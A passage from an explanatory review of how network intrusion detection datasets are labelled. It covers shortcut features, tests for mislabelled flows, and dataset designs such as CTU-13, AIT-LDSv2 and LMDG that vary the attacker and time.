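5. It prunes this tree to the k branches that classify the most flows, where the user chooses k.
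6. It repeats the whole process and returns the tree that agrees best, on average, with the others.

Fidelity is different from accuracy. A tree that copies all of a poor detector's decisions, including the mistakes, has perfect fidelity, which is what it needs to explain the detector.

For the address-and-time detector in the invented example, the tree would need only the source address and the end of the attack window. Jacobs and colleagues treat a tree that classifies most of the data with a handful of features as a strong sign of a shortcut, but add that the problem may instead be simple and not need machine learning. Someone who knows the network has to decide which is true. Jacobs and colleagues also suggest repeatedly removing the most important features, retraining the detector and extracting a new tree. With the Edge-IIoTset columns, removing the last perfect copy could take four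 rounds.

Jacobs and colleagues consider one confirmed shortcut enough to show that a detector can't be trusted, but finding none doesn't show that it can. Trustee is especially likely to miss shortcuts for rare attacks because it prunes the tree's smallest branches, which Jacobs and colleagues argue mostly reflect overfitting and can usually be ignored. A shortcut that identified the 11 Heartbleed flows in CIC-IDS2017 would be in one of those branches. Running Trustee separately for each attack, with equal numbers of attack and benign flows, would make it easier to find. Trustee can also produce a different tree when it is run again, so a rule that appears in several runs is better evidence than one that appears once.

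### Checking the labels

None of these checks shows whether the labels are right. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that dataset makers rarely publish the code and settings behind their features and labels, so users usually can't look up the labelling rule. Flood and colleagues offer two formulas that need only the flow table and help users decide where to look first.

The first looks for background traffic labelled as an attack:

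UGT(C) = flows in class C with a destination port in B ÷ all flows in C

B is a list of 14 ports that belong to services such as DNS (53), clock synchronisation (123) and device discovery (1900). UGT stands for "unclear ground truth". The second formula looks for flows that resemble another class:

WL(C) = flows in class C whose four nearest neighbours mostly have another label ÷ all flows in C

WL stands for "wrong label", and the nearest neighbours are the flows with the most similar features. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table compares them with what Flood and colleagues, and Engelen and colleagues before them, found in the packets:

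| Class | UGT | WL | What the packets show |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, Generic | 0.98 | 0.00 | Mostly DNS traffic |
| UNSW-NB15, Reconnaissance | 0.84 | 0.38 | About 80% Portmap requests |
| ToN-IoT, denial of service | 0.03 | 0.00 | DNS makes up 55% of the flows that worked |
| CIC-IDS2017, SQL injection | 0.00 | 0.63 | Many simple requests for a web page |
| CIC-IDS2017, Bot | 0.00 | 0.01 | About two thirds refused connections |
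| CIC-IDS2017, Web Brute Force | 0.00 | 0.06 | Mostly empty connections |

The port formula worked well on the Generic class, but its high score for Reconnaissance may be a false positive, because Portmap tells other machines which services are available, which an attacker would want to know. Flood and colleagues also tried the formula on CTU-13, which they had set aside for testing. About 20% of its results were false positives, because some of the botnets do use DNS and ICMP, the protocol behind ping. A low score can also mislead. In ToN-IoT's denial-of-service class, failed connections probably outnumber the DNS requests so heavily that the requests hardly affect the ratio.

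The neighbour formula found the page requests in the SQL injection class but missed the refused connections in the Bot class. Such misses are expected when a labelling rule makes the same error many times, because the mislabelled flows become one another's neighbours. If the flows in the invented data were described by behaviour alone, the 40 empty connections would be each other's neighbours, and the attack class would score close to zero although 40 of its 100 labels are wrong. The formula would work better on the benign class, where it would flag most of the ten late password guesses because they resemble the 60 correctly labelled as attacks.

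A high WL score doesn't prove that labels are wrong either, because two classes may be hard to tell apart. The score also depends on which traffic a class is compared with. In the first CTU-13 recording, traffic from the Neris botnet scored 0.0 against the normal flows and 1.0 against the unsorted background.

The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025) also recommends inspecting the flows that a trained model gets wrong, but warns that some datasets are so simple that a model fits even the faulty labels perfectly, which leaves no mistakes to inspect. It suggests checking whether the attacking machine contacted any machine besides the victim, and whether any other machine attacked the victim.

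Someone eventually has to inspect the packet capture. Flood and colleagues did this for one flow from each group of similar flows. They checked the label, whether the traffic passed between the attacker's and victim's networks, and whether the victim's replies suggested that the attack had run. If replies were missing or contained only resets, the attack had probably failed. When one flow didn't settle these questions, they sampled more.

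The method assumes that flows with the same destination port and nearly the same byte counts show the same behaviour. This assumption will sometimes be wrong, because an attack tool and a harmless program can both open an empty connection to the same port. Checking only one flow from a group can also miss labelling errors. If 10% of the group's labels are wrong, a randomly chosen flow still has a 90% chance of having the right label. If 29 random flows all have the right label, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the group's labels are wrong. Some of the questions also call for judgement, and Flood and colleagues did not ask the datasets' makers to confirm the answers.

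### How often researchers check

Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers from 2015 to 2023, most of them from leading security conferences, that used at least one of seven common datasets. They judged whether each paper took for granted that no feature was suspiciously strong and that the labels were right. Adding up their verdicts gives:

| Verdict | No suspiciously strong features | Labels are right |
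|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 28 | 33 |
| Partly assumed | 2 | 3 |
| Not assumed, or not relevant | 7 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 |

Only three papers appeared to examine raw packets, and only three appeared to investigate the model's mistakes. When a paper doesn't mention a check, the review counts that as an assumption, so it may miss checks that researchers made but didn't report. One reviewer judged all the papers, and a second judged a random quarter of them again. Many of the papers appeared before anyone had released corrected versions of the datasets.

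Galal recounts that, before the review, Arp and colleagues surveyed 30 papers from leading security venues and listed spurious correlations among the recurring pitfalls. Flood's 2025 thesis reports on the same 38 papers as the review, so it doesn't show whether practice has improved since 2023.

In 2026, Galal cited Reddy and Kumar's finding that no study of Edge-IIoTset had reported k-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into several parts and test on each in turn. This would have shown how much the scores varied, but it would not have exposed the shortcut, because Galal's perfect scores with the original recipe came from this kind of test.

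## Can labels be based on what happened instead?

Content-based labelling, the alternative to address-and-time labelling, marks traffic as an attack because its packets or log entries show the attack taking place. Several datasets are labelled at least partly this way. In a controlled testbed, though, the address and time are sometimes better evidence of an attack than the content.

### Where addresses and times work well

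Researchers who launch an attack themselves know which machine acted and why, which may not be clear from the packets. Flood and colleagues found an example in ISCX 2012. The dataset's documentation lists a Slowloris attack, which ties up a web server with unfinished requests, but the recording shows a flood of generic page requests, any one of which could have come from an ordinary visitor. The attack's name is wrong, but the address and time still identify the whole flood as an attack, which an analyst could not tell by reading one request at a time.

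The method is also cheap and easy to repeat. Anyone with the attack log and the script can produce the same labels again.

*CAM-LDS* (Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed designed to make such labels accurate. The dataset, from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), contains logs and network traffic from seven attack scenarios. A program runs each attack from a script and records the time and label of every command. The team rebuilt the network for each run and waited 15 minutes for start-up activity to settle. They also left at least 15 seconds between attack steps so that a late log entry would not fall into the next step. Nobody else was using the network, so almost everything recorded during a step came from the attack.

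The team deliberately included some steps that look like routine administration, such as collecting information about a system. Their purpose is clear only from the rest of the attack, so someone labelling a record of such a step by its content alone would have to guess.

CAM-LDS suits its purpose of testing whether language models can explain the traces of an attack. But it was recorded on an idle network with no users, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms a detector would raise. If people or scripts were working on the network during an attack, the attack's start and end times would no longer separate their activity from the attacker's.

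### Checking whether the attack worked

The smallest change is to keep the schedule and check each matching flow for signs of the attack. Engelen and colleagues did this for CIC-IDS2017 with a payload filter, which marks a flow as "attempted" if the attacker sent no data in it. The filter checks only the amount of data, so it also works on encrypted traffic. But a connection that carries data may still be harmless, and the filter can't find attacks that the schedule doesn't cover.

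Dataset makers can also record failures as they happen. In *LMDG*, Mabrouk, Hatem and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one machine uses it to reach others. Their labels record whether each step succeeded. Four of the seven attack scenarios failed, and the team kept them because many attacks on real networks also fail.

### Detailed labels in CTU-13

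The botnet dataset CTU-13 combines address-based labels with more detailed ones. FKIE-CAD's *CTU 13*, an entry in a catalogue of security datasets, describes how its makers assigned the main labels:

1. They labelled every flow "background".
2. They changed the label to "normal" for flows from university machines that they knew and controlled.
3. They changed it to "botnet" for flows to or from a machine that they had infected.

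These steps depend entirely on addresses, yet Stratosphere Laboratory's *Real attack traffic. Labelled. And free* describes every flow as manually labelled. Both accounts can be true if analysts wrote the rules and a program applied them. The laboratory has labelled at least one other recording this way. Garcia and Uhlíř (2013) say in *CTU-Capture-Malicious-Malware-GPC-1-1* that experts studied that recording's traffic and turned their findings into labelling rules. The ninth CTU-13 recording alone has about 185,000 flows from infected machines, so probably nobody read them one by one.

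The detailed labels also separate flows by direction. In its notes on the ninth recording, the Czech Technical University (CTU) warns users not to assume that "To-Botnet" flows are malicious, because unknown computers sent them to the infected machines. CTU also reports that outsiders tried to reach the machines through Remote Desktop before the team had infected any of them. A single "botnet" label for all traffic to or from these addresses would mix strangers' attacks with the malware's activity.

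Some labels name the activity as well. CTU gives these counts for another of its recordings, which is not part of CTU-13 and probably shows the Kelihos botnet:

| Activity of the infected machine | Flows |
|---|---|
| TCP connection attempts | 1,972,733 |
| DNS | 758,181 |
| Spam | 104,530 |
| Established TCP connections | 53,596 |
| UDP | 46,215 |

About two thirds of the botnet's flows are connection attempts, and fewer than 4% are spam. With a single "botnet" label, a spam detector's score would depend mostly on traffic that isn't spam. The detailed labels let researchers select the flows they want to study.

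### Tracing traffic to the program that sent it

A more precise method is to find out which program on a machine sent each flow. Mabrouk and colleagues call their version process tree labelling:

1. A tool called Caldera carries out the attack through agents, small programs running on the compromised machines. The team records each agent's process number and the start and end of each attack step.
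2. A script searches the Windows logs for every process that the agent started, every process that those started, and so on.
3. The script labels log entries from these processes if they fall within the step's time window.
4. For network traffic, it uses Windows records of which process made which connection. Researchers can then find the same connections in the packet capture.

If an employee's browser is running on the same machine during the attack, its traffic is still labelled benign, even though its address and time match the attack's. Times still set the limits of each process tree, and the team extended the end times to catch delayed activity.

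Mabrouk and colleagues argue that this is the most accurate of the automatic methods they reviewed. It should certainly be more accurate than labelling by time window on a busy machine. But it needs detailed logging on every machine involved, and it could miss malware that injects code into a program that was already running, because the agent did not start that program.

CREMEv3, another recent dataset, sounds similar but relies much more on time. Yudha, Lin and colleagues describe its labels as "event-based" in *A Scalable Multi-Datasource IDS Dataset with Technique and Lifecycle Labels*. A controller runs the attack techniques in turn and records when each one starts and stops. A script then labels the network traffic, system logs and host statistics from that period with the technique's name.

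The events therefore mark the start and end of a time window. Simulated users are also active during that window, and the published labelling rule includes no check of address, process or content. Taken literally, it would label their ordinary traffic as an attack too. That would make it less precise than the CIC-IDS2017 rule, which at least checks the two addresses.

Yudha and colleagues trained eight classifiers to identify the attack technique and raised the average F1 from 0.65 to 0.96 by selecting better features. These scores measure how well the classifiers predicted the labels, not whether the labels were correct. The team used an ordinary 80/20 split and left testing on real traffic to future work.

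### Searching the logs for signs of an attack

The labels in AIT-LDSv2, an older collection from the team behind CAM-LDS, depend more on the content of the logs. In *Maintainable Log Datasets for Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Landauer, Skopik and colleagues (2022) wrote rules that describe the log entries each attack step should leave behind. The rules have blanks for details that change between runs, such as the attacker's address and the start time. After each run, a program fills in the blanks and searches the logs for matching entries.

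For example, one step of an attack steals files by hiding their contents in DNS requests to the attacker's domain. A rule can label every DNS entry containing that domain as an attack and all other lookups as benign. This would avoid the fault in ToN-IoT, where ordinary lookups are labelled as attacks. Addresses and times still help to narrow the search, but an entry's contents must also match the attack.

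Someone has to write a rule for each attack step and each kind of log. The team wrote rules for eight kinds of log file and reports that some others contain unlabelled traces of the attack, so an unlabelled entry isn't necessarily benign.

Labels on logs may also be of little use for network traffic. *DeepChronos* (2026), which tests a detector on the network traffic from AIT-LDSv2, had to leave out some labelled phases because they don't show up in that traffic. Cracking stolen passwords on the server, for instance, need not produce any network traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá advise against deriving traffic labels from log files because it takes extra work and introduces uncertainty. They would use logs only to supplement labels assigned directly to the traffic.

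A later AIT dataset shows the weaknesses of both approaches. *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024) describes about 2.66 million alerts, collected by running three detection programs on AIT-LDSv2 and labelled both by time and by event. Late alerts, overlapping attack steps and false alarms that happened to occur during an attack made the time labels less accurate. The event labels could only be as accurate as the labels on the underlying logs, and some alerts had no event label. Alerts on which the two methods disagree would be a good place to start a manual review.

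### Reviewing records by hand

Manual review can use context that is hard to write into a rule, but few teams could check millions of flows by hand. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) limits the task to 51 scenarios with manually verified labels, each concerning a targeted set of log lines instead of a whole network's traffic.

Attacks carried out by people are harder to label because there is no script to consult. The CAM-LDS paper's review of earlier datasets describes CasinoLimit (2025), in which 114 security testers attacked a simulated casino network. The CasinoLimit team then labelled ten hours of activity by hand, with labels covering 67 attack techniques. UWF-ZeekData24 instead replaced student attackers with scripts, which its makers say reduced labelling errors and inaccurate times. Human attackers probably vary their behaviour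 more than a script does, so the scripted attacks may be less realistic.

### Can a classifier learn the labelling rule?

The main objection to content-based labels is that they can be circular. If a rule assigns labels using features that the classifier also receives, the classifier can simply learn the rule.

The Stratosphere Laboratory's labelling tool shows how this could happen. According to its documentation by Garcia and Valeros, the rules can use addresses, ports, protocol, connection state and the number of bytes, which are all common classifier inputs. An example rule in *Netflowlabeler*, an early release of the tool, labels all UDP traffic to or from port 53 as "Botnet-DGA", a name for malware that generates domain names and looks them up. The example is only there to illustrate how to write a rule, but a classifier trained on such labels could score perfectly by checking the protocol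 and port, without learning how a botnet's lookups differ from ordinary ones.

In an invented case, a network has 60 connections that carry password guesses. An analyst labels every connection with more than 20 packets as an attack. This catches 50 of the guesses, misses ten and wrongly includes five ordinary logins. One detector learns the 20-packet rule, and another finds exactly the 60 guesses:

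| Detector | F1 against the labels | F1 against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the 20-packet rule | 1.00 | 0.870 |
| Finds every guess and nothing else | 0.870 | 1.00 |

The better detector gets the lower score, as with address-and-time labels. The consequences on a new network are usually less severe, though, because a rule about packet counts may still catch many password guesses from another machine, whereas a rule about machine A's address would catch none. The perfect score is no evidence that the detector finds attacks the analyst's rule misses, and finding those attacks is a major reason for using machine learning.

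The payload filter is also partly circular, because a flow's byte count shows whether the attacker sent any data. The problem is smaller here because harmless connections also carry data, so a classifier can't identify attacks from that alone.

The best protection against circularity is to label from evidence that the detector doesn't receive. For a detector that works on flows, process records and the attack tool's log are good choices. Such evidence also helps when traffic is encrypted. Nobody can read the password guesses in an SSH recording, but the owners of a testbed control the server, and its login log can show which attempts failed. A researcher who has only the packet capture must label this traffic from packet sizes and timing, which a flow-based detector also uses, so the circularity is harder to avoid.

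Some attacks, such as port scans, also have no distinctive content in any single flow, so the label has to apply to a group of flows. LMDG records the scenario, the repetition and the attack step for each label, so researchers can test whether a detector identified the step as a whole.

### Giving attackers ordinary work

Even perfect labels don't remove the confounding if one machine sends all the attacks. Dataset makers can reduce it by launching attacks from several machines in turn, at different hours and with different tools and targets. The attacking machines also need to send ordinary traffic during the attacks.

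Suppose four machines take part in four sessions, and a different machine attacks each time. Every machine sends 100 ordinary flows per session, and the attacker also sends 100 attack flows. The table shows the highest F1 a detector could reach using only addresses and times. In the last column, for comparison, the attacker sends only attack flows during the session in which it attacks.

| Information used | Attacker also does ordinary work | Attacker only attacks |
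|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| Session | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| Address and session | 0.667 | 1.00 |

When machines take turns attacking, the address or the session alone is a poor predictor of an attack. The two together still identify every attack, unless the attacking machine also sends ordinary traffic during its session.

If the attacker's machine also sends ordinary traffic to the target server during the attack, address-and-time labelling marks those harmless flows as attacks. If its ordinary traffic goes only to other servers, the labels are correct, but a model can still identify the attacks from the combination of source, target and time. Address-and-time labels are therefore most reliable in testbeds where this shortcut is strongest. To avoid both problems, a dataset needs labels that can distinguish two flows between the same machines at the same moment. Process records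 can provide these, and so can an attack tool that logs the source port of each connection it opens.

Flood and colleagues likewise recommend including normal use of the attacked service, since a model may otherwise learn incidental details of how the attack was generated. A team that labels by address and time can still change which machines attack and hold out whole sessions for testing, which at least shows whether a detector has memorised one machine.

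### What the DetGen experiment showed

Flood and colleagues used DetGen, a tool for generating network traffic, to produce the 60 varied web floods described earlier, at network speeds from 1 to 50 megabits per second. They then added the floods to CIC-IDS2017.

The average similarity between flows was 0.89, compared with 0.98 in the original Hulk class, on a scale where 1 means identical. When plotted, training and test data from different runs of the generator overlapped much less than the training and test data from the original class, which almost coincided.

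The experiment shows that a few settings can produce a more demanding test. It doesn't show that training on varied floods gives a better detector, because Flood and colleagues report no detector scores for the new data. They also didn't set out to vary the attacker's address, the time of the attack or the tool. The new floods come from a different setup than the surrounding benign traffic, so a detector might recognise traces of the generator instead of the attack.

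### Which datasets vary the attacker, time or target?

The ninth CTU-13 recording is an early attempt to capture the same machines both clean and infected. The team ran ten clean machines for almost two hours, then infected them one at a time over about 40 minutes. The address alone can't separate clean from infected traffic, but the time still can. The clean recording is only 2.5 megabytes, compared with about a gigabyte for the infected machines. Users should check how the flows from before the infections are labelled, because a rule based on these addresses alone would label them as botnet traffic.

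AIT-LDSv2 repeats one attack in eight separate networks. For each network, a program chose new addresses, the hour at which the attack started, and settings for the attack tools. A scan might cover 100 ports or 2,000, and cracking a password takes between 30 and 90 minutes. Researchers can train a detector on seven networks and test it on the eighth.

Some regularities remain in the data. Every network has the same attack scenario, and the main attack usually falls in the last two days because the team wanted at least three days of training data before it. A detector could therefore use the time since the recording began. The theft of files through DNS is an exception, because the team started it at the beginning so that a detector trained on the first days would learn it as normal behaviour.

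Datasets from 2025 and 2026 adopt different parts of this approach:

| Dataset | Basis of the labels | What varies | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDG (2025) | Process trees within time windows | Target machines, subnets and days | All attacks enter through the same server |
| CREMEv3 (2025) | Start and stop times | Techniques and their order | Attackers and ordinary users have separate machines |
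| CasinoLimit (2025) | Manual review | 114 human attackers | Only ten hours of activity |
| CAM-LDS (2026) | Times of attack steps | Techniques, over 34 runs | No ordinary users |

CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, also from 2026, still uses the older design with a single attacker.

LMDG comes closest to the design with rotating attackers. Its 35 attacks took place over ten days alongside simulated employee activity, and they passed through machines that the simulated employees also used. But its first 13 days contain no attacks, so the date alone identifies more than half of the recording as benign. Researchers could leave those days out and hold back whole subnets for testing. They would also need to score the first two attack steps separately, because every attack begins with an outside login to the same SSH server, followed by a move to another internal machine. A detector that learned to recognise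 that login could seem to detect all seven kinds of attack.
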